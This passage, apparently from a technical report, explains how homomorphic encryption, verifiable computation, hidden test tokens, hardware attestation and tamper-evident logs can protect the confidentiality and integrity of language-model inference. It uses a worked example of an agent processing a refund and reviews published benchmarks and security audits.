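Both answers are right, since 1 + 1 is 0 in arithmetic that tracks only whether a number is odd or even. These two operations are enough to build any computation on bits, including a check that a price is at most 50 dollars.

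Cryptographers call the remainder the noise. The scheme needs it, because without e every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and anyone could find p by looking for common factors. But the noise grows as the server computes. The ciphertexts above start with noise of 7 and 9. Adding them gives 16, and multiplying them gives 63. If the server then multiplies the product by 5012 twice, the noise rises to 441 and then to 3,087. This is more than 1001, so dividing by 1001 leaves a remainder of 84. Because 84 is even, the client decrypts 0, although the server multiplied only encryptions of 1.

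A larger p allows more multiplications, but a language model needs a great many in a row. Gentry solved this with bootstrapping.

1. The client gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key.
2. The server takes a noisy ciphertext and carries out the decryption procedure on it, using the encrypted key. Every step of this procedure is itself a computation on encrypted data.
3. The result is a new encryption of the same bit. Its noise comes only from the steps of the decryption procedure, however noisy the old ciphertext was.

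The server never sees the bit or the key. Bootstrapping works only if the old ciphertext's noise is still below the limit and the decryption procedure is simple enough to leave room for further operations. It is also slow, because replacing one ciphertext requires running the whole decryption procedure on encrypted data.

### A wrong calculation also decrypts

Suppose the client asks for the sum of the ciphertexts 5012 and 7016, and the server returns their product, 35,164,192. The client decrypts it and gets 1 instead of 0. She can't detect the error, because the product is also a valid ciphertext that decrypts normally and she doesn't already know the right answer.

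In this small example, the size of the number might make her suspicious, but the server could instead return 5012 + 7016 + 7016 = 19,044, which also decrypts to 1 and is about as large as the correct sum. Practical schemes bring ciphertexts back to a standard size, so size gives no such clue.

FHE alone therefore gives confidentiality but not integrity. In the refund run, the provider could apply a smaller model to the encrypted prompt. If it had the client's public encryption key, it could even write a refusal, encrypt it and return that. FHE researchers usually assume that the provider won't do such things. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption on Llama 3 model for privacy preserving LLM inference* (Abdennebi, Kara and Lahlou, 2026) assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which runs the model faithfully but tries to learn the client's data.

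### CKKS and packed ciphertexts

Language models compute with fractions, and encrypting those fractions bit by bit would be very slow. Most FHE systems for language models instead use CKKS, which Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. CKKS computes with approximate numbers and treats the encryption noise as a small rounding error.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, describe the scheme in detail. The client multiplies her numbers by a scaling factor Δ, rounds them and packs them into one polynomial, pt. The secret key sk is another polynomial. She picks a random polynomial a and small noise e, and the ciphertext is the pair (a, b) with

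b = −a·sk + pt + e (mod Q)

where Q is a very large whole number. To decrypt, she computes a·sk + b, which leaves pt + e. To anyone else, a and b look random. The assumption that nobody can recover sk from such pairs is called Ring Learning With Errors, or Ring-LWE.

The polynomial typically has 65,536 coefficients. In the variant that Park and colleagues use, a ciphertext holds the same number of values, each in its own slot. One addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once, which saves much computation.

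However, these operations combine only numbers in the same slot, while a matrix product needs sums across slots. The server can move numbers between slots with a rotation, which shifts the whole list. To add up (1, 2, 3, 4), for example, it rotates the list by two places to get (3, 4, 1, 2) and adds the two lists, which gives (4, 6, 4, 6). It then rotates this by one place and adds again, which gives (10, 10, 10, 10). Rotations take much more computation than additions because the server has to convert each rotated list back to the client's key. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) presents a matrix multiplication method designed to use fewer rotations.

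Each multiplication also makes Q smaller. With Δ = 1000, the client stores 1.5 as 1500 and 2.25 as 2250. Their product, 3,375,000, includes Δ twice, so the server divides it by 1000 to get 3375, which represents 3.375. This step, called rescaling, also divides Q by about Δ. A ciphertext therefore starts with a limited number of levels and loses one with each multiplication. At level zero, the server has to bootstrap it before multiplying again.

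CKKS bootstrapping restores the ciphertext modulus Q but does not remove the noise, and it uses up many of the levels it restores. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) notes that bootstrapping is slow and adds further approximation error. Ordinary CKKS bootstrapping is designed for values between −1 and 1, and its precision drops quickly outside this range.

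### Replacing softmax with polynomials

CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server has to replace functions such as softmax with polynomials. The exponential in softmax, for example, is roughly

eˣ ≈ 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6

At x = −0.5 this gives 0.604, close to the true value of 0.607. At x = −5 it gives −12.3, while the true value is 0.007. Accuracy over a wider range requires a polynomial of higher degree, which uses more levels. With the usual method, degree 63 takes six levels and degree 1,023 takes ten. Softmax also divides by a sum, so the server needs a polynomial for division as well.

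Unusually large values inside the model make this much harder. Park and colleagues found that inputs to a normalization step in Llama models reached 2,244. They reduced the maximum to 7.65 by putting a few fixed tokens before the prompt. They also multiplied the model's internal values by matrices that spread one large value over many positions. For example, such a matrix can turn (0, 0, 0, 8) into four values of size 4. Matching changes to the weights keep the model's output the same, so neither technique requires retraining.

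*PowerSoftmax* describes another approach: replacing the functions that are awkward to compute under encryption before training the model. This can make encrypted inference faster, but it may not work well for large models. It also produces a different model, so if the customer asked for the original, even honestly run encrypted inference would not mean that the right model ran.

The approximations don't have to reduce quality much. Park and colleagues simulated the errors of CKKS on unencrypted data and found that 12 bits of precision left the perplexity of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B unchanged. With nine bits, Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 6.13 to 6.33. Guzelhan and colleagues report accuracy losses of up to 1.5% on three language tasks for BERT-Tiny, a very small model.

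### How long encrypted inference takes

*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of the field, counts 20 CKKS systems that run language models from start to finish, with up to 8 billion parameters. Only a fifth of the surveyed implementations both keep the whole prompt encrypted and run a standard model without retraining or replacing parts of it. The review puts the gap between encrypted and ordinary inference at a factor of roughly 10,000. It concludes that CKKS inference is now feasible in principle but still impractical for many applications in which a person waits for the answer.

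Published times are hard to compare because some come from complete runs and others from calculations. Park and colleagues cite figures for the earlier systems THOR, NEXUS, MOAI and Cerium. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) presents another system, AR-HE, with measurements for a small model and projections for larger ones.

| System | Model | Encrypted input | Hardware | Time | Kind of figure |
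|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | 128 tokens | One A100 | 602 s for the input | Reported run |
| NEXUS | Llama-3-8B | 8 tokens | Four A100s | 51.84 s per token | Amortized |
| MOAI | Llama-3-8B | 8 tokens | One A100 | 224.53 s for the input | Reported total |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | Eight H100s; eight B200s | 295 s; 134 s for the input | Reported for an implementation |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s for the input, then 33 s per output token | Reported for a complete implementation |
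| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | Whole prompt | H100s | 4,630 s for the prompt step, 544 s per generated step | Measured |
| AR-HE | Llama-3-8B | Context of 32 tokens | H100s | 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per generated step | Projected |

An amortized time is the total time divided by the number of tokens or inputs processed together, so a single user may wait longer than that.

Park and colleagues handle long prompts by encrypting only the end. The server processes the first 3,968 tokens unencrypted and uses CKKS for the remaining 128. This suits a client whose prompt is mostly non-sensitive background. In a later presentation, they report 15 seconds to the first output token and one second for each token after that, on eight RTX 5090s with 128 encrypted tokens.

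AR-HE is slower but runs the whole generation loop under encryption. The server selects each token and feeds it back into the model without decrypting it, so the client can stay offline until the reply is finished. Storing earlier results in encrypted form, packing ciphertexts more fully, skipping unnecessary work and using several GPUs reduced the time for each generation step from 4,715 seconds to 544. The polynomial approximations sometimes changed which token scored highest, and the paper reports the steps where this happened.

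Other results cover less than a full run. *Cachemir* (2026) measured the parts of its system separately and estimated the total. For competing systems, it multiplied theoretical operation counts by average times per operation, so its comparisons are between estimates. *LEAF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the time for one kind of block in BERT-base from 5,378 seconds to 53.4, but the whole model doesn't speed up by the same factor. Abdennebi and colleagues report a latency of 237 milliseconds for Llama 3 on an ordinary processor, but they encrypted only some of its layers.

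Multiplying by weight matrices can take longer than bootstrapping. *MOAI* (2026) gives a breakdown for Llama-3-8B with a one-token input, in which the listed operations of one layer take about 24 seconds of amortized GPU time. Multiplying encrypted values by weight matrices outside the attention heads takes about 18 of those seconds, and the separately listed bootstraps take 3.4. In AR-HE, by contrast, each generation step originally needed 11,751 bootstraps.

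Bootstrapping has become fast in some settings. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) reports bootstrapping a ciphertext with 32,768 real values in 6.1 milliseconds on one RTX PRO 6000. But this setting gives 7.4 bits of precision, well below the 12 that Park and colleagues chose for Llama, and allows only one multiplication before the next bootstrap. A model would need many more of these bootstraps than of slower ones that allow more multiplications.

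Proving inference now takes much less computation than running it on encrypted data. Sable's overhead ratio is about 50, compared with about 10,000 for FHE on smaller models. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) recommends trusted execution environments, which protect data in isolated hardware, for large-scale confidential inference today and regards FHE as a long-term goal.

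### The lattice results of November 2026

The secrecy of CKKS depends on Ring-LWE, a problem about structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a structured lattice has extra algebraic regularity that makes computation faster. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published several results about lattice cryptography, most prominently a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. Its running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

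*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that the algorithm applies to some versions of Ring-LWE. But against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards that use structured lattices, it would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions. CIRG expects the attack to improve. Anthropic reported no better attacks that use ordinary computers against mainstream lattice systems, though CIRG mentions separate work that slightly speeds up such attacks on structured lattices.

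The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) also assessed the results and said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. CIRG did not mention homomorphic encryption in its assessment, and NIST expressed confidence only in its own standards, so neither gave a verdict on CKKS.

Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers but did not name the affected systems.

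### Adding a proof to the encrypted computation

A server can prove its work on the ciphertexts as it would any other computation. The equations describe the additions, multiplications, rotations and bootstraps that turn the encrypted prompt into the encrypted reply. The client checks the proof before decrypting. Cryptographers call this combination verifiable FHE. In the toy example, a server that returned the product instead of the sum could not produce a valid proof.

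The numbers CKKS encrypts are approximate, but its operations on ciphertexts use exact integer arithmetic, so a proof doesn't have to allow for rounding differences between GPUs. As with any proof of inference, the client also needs a trusted commitment to the weights. Integrity then depends on the soundness of the proof, for example a zkSNARK, and confidentiality depends on the encryption.

Proving an encrypted run is slow because the two slowdowns multiply. If encrypted inference takes 10,000 times as long as ordinary inference, and proving takes 50 times as long as the encrypted run, the proof takes 500,000 times as long as ordinary inference. The factor of 50 is only an illustration, since Sable achieves it for ordinary model arithmetic, not for operations on ciphertexts.

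### Hidden test tokens

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposes a protocol that takes less computation and uses the secrecy of the prompt to test the provider, who can't tell which inputs are being used as checks.

1. A trusted party runs the model on many short sequences of tokens and publishes the resulting scores.
2. The client picks one of these sequences at random, usually three tokens long, and inserts its tokens at random positions in her prompt. She sets the model's attention so that the test tokens and the real prompt can't affect each other.
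3. She encrypts everything, and the provider runs the model without knowing which tokens are the test.
4. She decrypts the scores and compares those at the test positions with the published ones.

The test detects very small changes to the model. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, rounding differences changed the scores by at most about 11 in total. Compressing the weights to 8 bits changed them by at least 3,499, and even a single additional training step changed them by at least 471. The researchers recommend a threshold of 15 to 20.

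The extra work for the provider is small, because three more tokens add 3% to a 100-token prompt. The client also has little to do. But the protocol assumes that the weights are public, and someone trustworthy has to prepare the scores. It also doesn't check random sampling, for which the researchers suggest a small separate proof.

The test also checks only the positions of the test tokens. With some privacy methods, the provider can still tell where one token ends and the next begins. If it left out one random token from a prompt of 100 plus three test tokens, it would pass 97% of the time. This would save it almost nothing, but a missing "not" in an agent's instruction could change what the agent does. The paper therefore advises against using this protocol alone with privacy methods that reveal token boundaries.

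The second protocol checks every position. The client also adds one of 100 secret patterns to the prompt's internal representation, and a small program looks for that pattern in the model's output at each position. A provider that skips some positions has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern, which is a far weaker guarantee than a cryptographic proof gives.

Honest providers can fail too, because the rule requires a match at every position and the program recognized the pattern only about 99% of the time on Llama-3.2-1B. If errors at different positions were independent, about 72% of honest runs on a 128-token prompt would contain at least one error. The researchers acknowledge that the protocol can both reject honest work and accept dishonest work.

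The researchers tested its speed with SIGMA instead of FHE. SIGMA is a form of secure multi-party computation, in which two servers work on data that neither can read alone. For example, the client could split 42 into 900 and −858 and send one part to each server. If both servers multiply their part by 3, they get 2,700 and −2,574, which add up to 126. The servers have to exchange messages for operations such as softmax.

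With Llama-2-7B and a 128-token prompt on an A100, the protocol took 22.1 seconds to generate one token and 2,260 seconds to generate 100. zkLLM needed 369.7 and 35,860 seconds to prove replies of the same lengths, so the protocol was about 15 times faster. That comparison predates Sable, which is much faster than zkLLM, but Sable ran on a newer GPU and does not hide the prompt from the provider.

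The protocol with FHE was still slower than a proof in early 2026. The paper compares THOR, which took about ten minutes to run BERT-base on 128 encrypted tokens, with zkLLM, which took 74 seconds to prove inference on 2,048 tokens for a similarly small model. Test tokens therefore make sense for a client who already uses encrypted inference and wants some verification with little extra overhead, but a client who only wants verification would do better with a proof.

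### Two servers that do not collude

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) offers both privacy and verification without FHE. The client sends her request to two servers, neither of which learns anything about it. She checks the result using information the model's owner publishes with the weights.

The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, which on its own doesn't verify the result. Each server does no more work than it would for ordinary inference. The client needs 179 MB of storage to use Llama 2-70B, compared with 140 GB to run the model on her own machine.

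The two-server scheme works even if both servers try to cheat, as long as they don't cooperate. Refereed delegation needs at least one honest server, and both servers can read the request. The client can't check cryptographically that two companies aren't sharing data, so she has to rely on contracts, competition or different legal jurisdictions. The weights must also be open, because a company with a closed model would have to give them to a second operator. The client would also need the published checking information.

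### Tool calls end the encryption

An agent has to act on the model's output, and most outside tools can't act on encrypted data. In the refund run, the first model call produces a request to look up an order. If the shop uses FHE to hide the run from its model provider, the shop's program has to decrypt this request before it can query the database. The program then encrypts the lookup result for the second model call, decrypts the refund request which that call produces, and sends the amount to the payment company.

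The provider sees none of this text, but it can see how many calls the run makes and, unless the shop pads the inputs, how long they are. The shop, its database and the payment company all handle unencrypted data. FHE therefore protects the individual model calls but not the tool calls between them. AR-HE lets the client stay offline while the model writes a reply, but an agent's client has to come back online whenever the model requests a tool.

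Partial encryption is also less convenient for agents. In the design by Park and colleagues, the server first does any document searches and step-by-step reasoning in plain text, and the confidential part comes at the end of the prompt. In their presentation's example, a user looking for a tea house in Taipei encrypts only her final message, which contains the street and the time. An agent often needs confidential details earlier. The shop can't look up an order without the order number, and every later step depends on the result. Any later token that draws on encrypted tokens in the prompt also requires encrypted computation.

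At 15 seconds for the first token and one second for each further token, a 100-token reply takes almost two minutes. An agent run with 50 such replies would take about 95 minutes, even if no prompt exceeded 128 encrypted tokens.

A proof from the provider covers only the ciphertext, so it also leaves decryption and later steps unverified. The shop's program could decrypt a request to refund 42 dollars and send the payment company a request for 420. An auditor would need separate evidence that the program decrypted the reply correctly and passed on the same amount.

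## Hardware attestation: a signed statement of which code is loaded

Attestation can provide evidence about the shop's own program as well as the model call, because it works with any software. A chip signs a statement identifying the software loaded in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the operator isn't meant to read or alter. The software runs at close to normal speed, and the provider can serve its usual floating-point model, but the verifier has to trust the chip's maker. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) treats such evidence as a lower-overhead alternative to zero-knowledge proofs.

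Several companies sell inference in TEEs. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes one such service, and WhatsApp uses TEEs to summarize encrypted messages. Most AI requests still lack this protection. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon rent out TEEs but don't offer them through their main model APIs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic don't document any confidential inference. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing confidential inference. Miller also estimates that specialist TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day.

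### From a hash to an encrypted channel

Engineers call the hash of the loaded software its measurement. A client checks it as follows.

1. The developer builds the software and publishes its measurement as the approved value.
2. When the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the software as it loads.
3. The software generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
4. The client sends a nonce.
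5. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the new public key.
6. The client checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the nonce is hers and that the measurement matches the approved value.
7. She uses the public key to set up an encrypted channel and sends her prompt through it.

If the software loads in pieces c₁, c₂ and so on, the hardware can keep a running hash:

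mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Each value depends on all the earlier pieces, so someone who altered the startup program could not restore the approved value by loading the correct model server afterwards.

If all of a client's checks succeed, the client has evidence that the machine started the approved software in a genuine TEE (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). This evidence covers only startup, so the report stays the same if the software later reads a file that nobody measured.

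Language models also need a GPU, which is a separate chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine on the main processor, and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU. The two chips encrypt the traffic between them. The GPU produces its own signed report and releases its session keys only after the reports pass verification.

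In the refund run, a router between the shop and the provider would see only encrypted text, so it could not read the order or change the refund request. This protection depends on the last step, which ties the channel to the attested key. If that tie is weak, a client may check one machine and send her data to another. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the two together and found that none fully prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The weakness affected WhatsApp's system, among others. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, is now applying formal verification to the protocols.

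### How much confidential GPUs slow a model down

Three groups published measurements in 2026, all on NVIDIA GPUs with Intel TDX.

| Source | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Dense and mixture-of-experts models | 13 to 27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |
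| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 3% |

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides the difference by the confidential speed. The table divides by the ordinary speed, so its figures are lower. Users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token.

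The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down in confidential mode, with Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measuring matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and instructions between the CPU and the GPU, since each transfer needs encryption and some fixed preparation. In tests by Asad and Grunseid, sending the GPU one instruction took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and a simulated generation step with about 181 instructions took 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the instructions into one package, the slowdown fell to 4%.

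This explains much of the spread in the table. Standard serving software sends many small transfers and can lose 30 to 40% of its throughput, while software adapted to confidential mode loses very little. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one test by changing a single setting. The lowest figures come from Confidential.ai, a company with a commercial interest in the technology, and exclude the time for attestation and virtual machine startup. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which sells TEE-based inference, and most of their B300 figures are single measurements.

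Even the higher losses are small compared with the overhead of proofs. A 17.5% loss means an overhead ratio of about 1.2 relative to ordinary GPU serving, whereas Anthropic reports ratios of 70 to 95 for FlashProve. With the same loss, the 50-call agent run that takes 77 minutes to prove with Sable would take only about 20 seconds longer than usual.

### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

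TEEs can protect a company's weights as well as its customers' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that does both. Its central part is a loader, a small program that decrypts the weights and prompts and runs the model. The loader gets access to the weights in four steps.

1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form, and a separate key server holds the key.
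2. The loader starts in a TEE and sends the key server a signed report containing a new public key.
3. The key server checks the report. If the measurement is on its approved list, it encrypts the weight key with the loader's public key and sends it back.
4. The loader decrypts the weights inside the protected environment.

A modified loader would have a different measurement, so it would not get the key. Customers can protect their prompts similarly, by encrypting them with a key that only the attested software can use.

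Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's own design, which keeps most of the serving software outside the protected part so that engineers can change it often without affecting security. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which requires several engineers to have reviewed the code.

Anthropic described this as early research. Some AI chips did not fully support confidential computing, so the company would still rely on its data-center providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. Customers would also have to trust whoever runs the key server, and Anthropic was considering letting other parties run independent key servers.

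A measurement may not identify which model is loaded. In a design meant mainly for secrecy, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general loader that works with many models. The loader's measurement would be the same whether it loaded a large model or a small one.

### Signing a benchmark result

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that includes the model in the signed evidence. It is for cases where the provider won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its test questions.

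1. The provider and the auditor each check the TEE's report, then send it their encrypted files.
2. The TEE decrypts and hashes the model, the test program and the questions.
3. It runs the test and produces a single score.
4. It publishes a signed statement that ties the score to the three hashes.
5. Later, a customer sends a prompt to a TEE that loads the model and compares its hash with the published one. The reply comes with a statement linking the model, the prompt, the response and the score.

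This addresses Ristea and Mavroudis's concern that users may not get the configuration that passed a test. The protocol also has an optional step in which a TEE compresses a model and signs a statement that the compressed version came from the original. An auditor can then test the compressed version, though it may behave differently from the original.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit model on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores outside it and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave run therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run, with a factor of 2.2 due to the enclave and 21.7 due to using processors instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to reduce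 the overhead to as little as a factor of five. The later GPU measurements suggest it could be even lower.

### What the auditors found

WhatsApp's owner, Meta, hired the security company Trail of Bits to review its system before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly. It left the other eight, all minor, and gave its reasons for each. The account describes several kinds of failure:

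- Unmeasured inputs: the system read configuration files and hardware descriptions that the measurement did not cover, and these could change what the approved software did. Meta now restricts what the configuration files may contain, and a new startup program checks the hardware descriptions.
- Unverified patch levels: the client relied on the firmware's own report of its version. It now checks a certificate signed by the chip maker, AMD.
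- Missing freshness: the report did not include a random value from the client, so an old report could pass as new. Each report now includes one.

Trail of Bits considers these implementation errors rather than flaws in the idea of a TEE, but expects other systems to have similar errors.

Daniel Kang's group audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring classes of failure. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) summarizes the audit, which is titled *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*. In some cases, verification succeeded even though the model was not the expected one. In others, nobody had checked the generation settings, or there was no evidence that the CPU and GPU had taken part in the same inference.

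Incidents in November 2026 also involved software and operations. An attacker could read requests at Phala even though the hardware worked as designed, because, according to Miller, the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, NEAR AI, a flaw in the model-serving software inside the TEE caused the incident.

### From the code to the response

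These findings all concern the difference between knowing which program a machine loaded and knowing what that program did for a particular customer. Establishing what it did requires further checks.

| Question | Evidence needed besides the software's measurement |
|---|---|
| Which model ran? | A hash of the weights, computed in the TEE and compared with an approved value |
| With which settings? | A signed record of the precision, temperature and other settings |
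| Did the attested GPU do the work? | A GPU report tied to the same session |
| Does this response belong to this request? | A signature from the attested key that covers both, along with the client's nonce |

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a service that combines several of these. The service commits to its weights and configuration when it starts, then signs each output with a key tied to the TEE. An auditor can check a signed response without having the weights. They caution that AI systems still lack the key-management infrastructure to do this at commercial scale.

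The shop could use this kind of signature to show which model produced the refund request and what text the model was given, but not that the text was true.

The signature also depends on the code that produces it. Anthropic's sampling bug, which put Thai and Chinese characters into English replies, could have occurred in a TEE with every signature still valid. A cryptographic proof that covered the sampling rule would have failed, because it checks the computation's result, not the program's identity.

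Attestation also does not guarantee privacy. Kang notes that an approved program could return the right answer and still write the customer's prompt to a log outside the TEE.

### Rebuilding, recording and proving the software

Supporters of attestation answer that the software can be open to inspection. A measurement is a hash, so someone has to connect it to source code that people can read. A reproducible build produces the same program, bit for bit, whoever does the build, so anyone can build the program from the published source code and compare its measurement with the one in the chip's report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished program.

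Cohere's *Security Model* lists an open, reproducible build process among the parts customers must trust, and Cohere itself and the cloud provider among those they need not trust. Some of the hardware vendors' firmware is still closed. Trail of Bits found that full reproducibility was still difficult for WhatsApp.

Public append-only logs of approved software help later auditors and make it harder to secretly give one customer a special version. But people still have to read the code. The company teemoon reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software from July 2026. It flagged a missing password in August but did not find the two flaws that an attacker used in November. According to Miller, this software has had no professional audits apart from a 2025 audit of a shared component.

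Formal verification could replace some of this reading with proofs about the program. Kang's project Confine has produced two examples. Verity runs Qwen3-0.6B, with a proof that each successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and goes only to the customer who asked. Bastion starts from an existing program for Llama-2-7B, with a proof that the compiled version can't create or change files and can send output only through one private channel. This proof covers privacy but doesn't show that the answers are correct. Both models are far smaller than those leading companies serve, and the guarantees depend on stated assumptions.

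None of these measures removes the need to trust the hardware. Flashbots, a research organization, notes that an attestation report gives the processor's model, firmware version and starting state, but not its location, so a client can't tell whether the machine is in a guarded data center. This matters because someone with physical access who extracted the chip's signing key could forge reports. Yin and Wang also found that reports on systems with several GPUs did not yet cover the software that controls the connections between the GPUs.

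Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes results harder to fake but weakens secrecy, because a single broken TEE would expose the weights and the test questions.

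## How tamper-evident logs work

Proofs and attestation are evidence about what a program computed at one time. An auditor who investigates a refund months later also needs to know whether the shop has edited its records since the program ran. A tamper-evident log lets the auditor detect those edits. It needs only hashes and signatures, so it adds very little computation to an agent run.

### Chaining entries together

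The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash that covers both the entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

The refund run has eight events, so its chain ends with h₈, which depends on all of them. If somebody later changes the amount in entry 6, the refund call, the entry no longer matches h₆. Replacing h₆ breaks the match with h₇, and replacing h₇ breaks the match with h₈. Deleting an earlier entry or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

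However, somebody who controls the whole chain can recompute h₆, h₇ and h₈ in a fraction of a millisecond and produce a valid chain for a false history. The chain therefore protects the record only if someone else holds its latest value. If the shop sends h₈ to the auditor when the run ends, she needs to keep only those 32 bytes to detect a later rewrite, because any rewritten chain will end in a different value.

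The last entry is the easiest to alter undetected, because no later hash depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated agent events. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the end of the log.

Hash chains are also inconvenient for checking one old entry in a long log, because the auditor needs every later link. In a log of 80 million entries, an entry has 40 million links after it on average, or about 800 megabytes of hashes, as Crosby and Wallach calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their design arranges the hashes in a tree, so the same check needs only about 3,100 bytes.

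### Protecting entries written before a break-in

A machine can't always send its latest hash to someone else after every entry. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a log that uses a secret key that changes with every entry to protect older entries even if an attacker later takes over the machine.

1. The logging machine picks a random key A₁ and sends it in encrypted form to a trusted machine.
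2. For entry j, it computes the next value of a hash chain, Yⱼ.
3. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code, Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). This is a keyed hash that only somebody with Aⱼ can produce.
4. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the shop's machine just after it finishes entry 6. He finds A₇ but can't run the hash function backward to get A₆, so he can't produce a valid code for an altered refund call. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can compute every later key and check every code. The scheme also encrypts each entry with a key derived from Aⱼ, so the attacker can't read the earlier entries either.

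The attacker can write whatever he likes as entries 7 and 8, because he has their keys. If he breaks in before the machine has erased A₆, he can forge entry 6 as well. He can also delete old entries, but the trusted machine will notice the next time it receives the log. The logging machine ends each finished log with a closing entry and then erases the last key, so that an attacker can't pass off a shortened log as complete. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout.

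Operators can adjust how often a logging machine contacts the trusted machine. If attackers might take over a machine in any given minute, it should send its entries at least once a minute, while a better-protected machine can wait longer. Several logging machines can also record each other's chain values, so an attacker who rewrites one log would also have to change the copies of its old values on the other machines to hide the rewrite.

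This design protects an honest shop from a later intruder, but not a customer from a dishonest shop, which could keep a copy of A₁ and rewrite everything the trusted machine hasn't yet received. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes Kelsey's caution that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. The customer also can't check the codes herself, because that requires the keys, and anyone who has the keys can forge entries.

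### Merkle tree logs

With a Merkle tree, anyone who has the root can check an entry without a secret key. The eight events of the refund run become the leaves:

```
                   root
             /              \
          N14                N58
         /    \             /    \
      N12      N34       N56      N78
      /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
     L1  L2   L3  L4    L5  L6   L7  L8
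```

L6 is the hash of entry 6, N56 is the hash of L5 and L6 together, and N14 covers entries 1 to 4. To prove that entry 6 is in the log, the shop gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: L5, N78 and N14. She then works her way up the tree:

1. L6 = H(0, entry 6)
2. N56 = H(1, L5, L6)
3. N58 = H(1, N56, N78)
4. root = H(1, N14, N58)

If the result equals the root she received earlier, entry 6 was in the log at that position. This is an inclusion proof. A changed amount would give a different L6 and so a different root. The 0 and 1 distinguish entries from internal nodes. Without them, somebody could present the pair L5 and L6 as a log entry.

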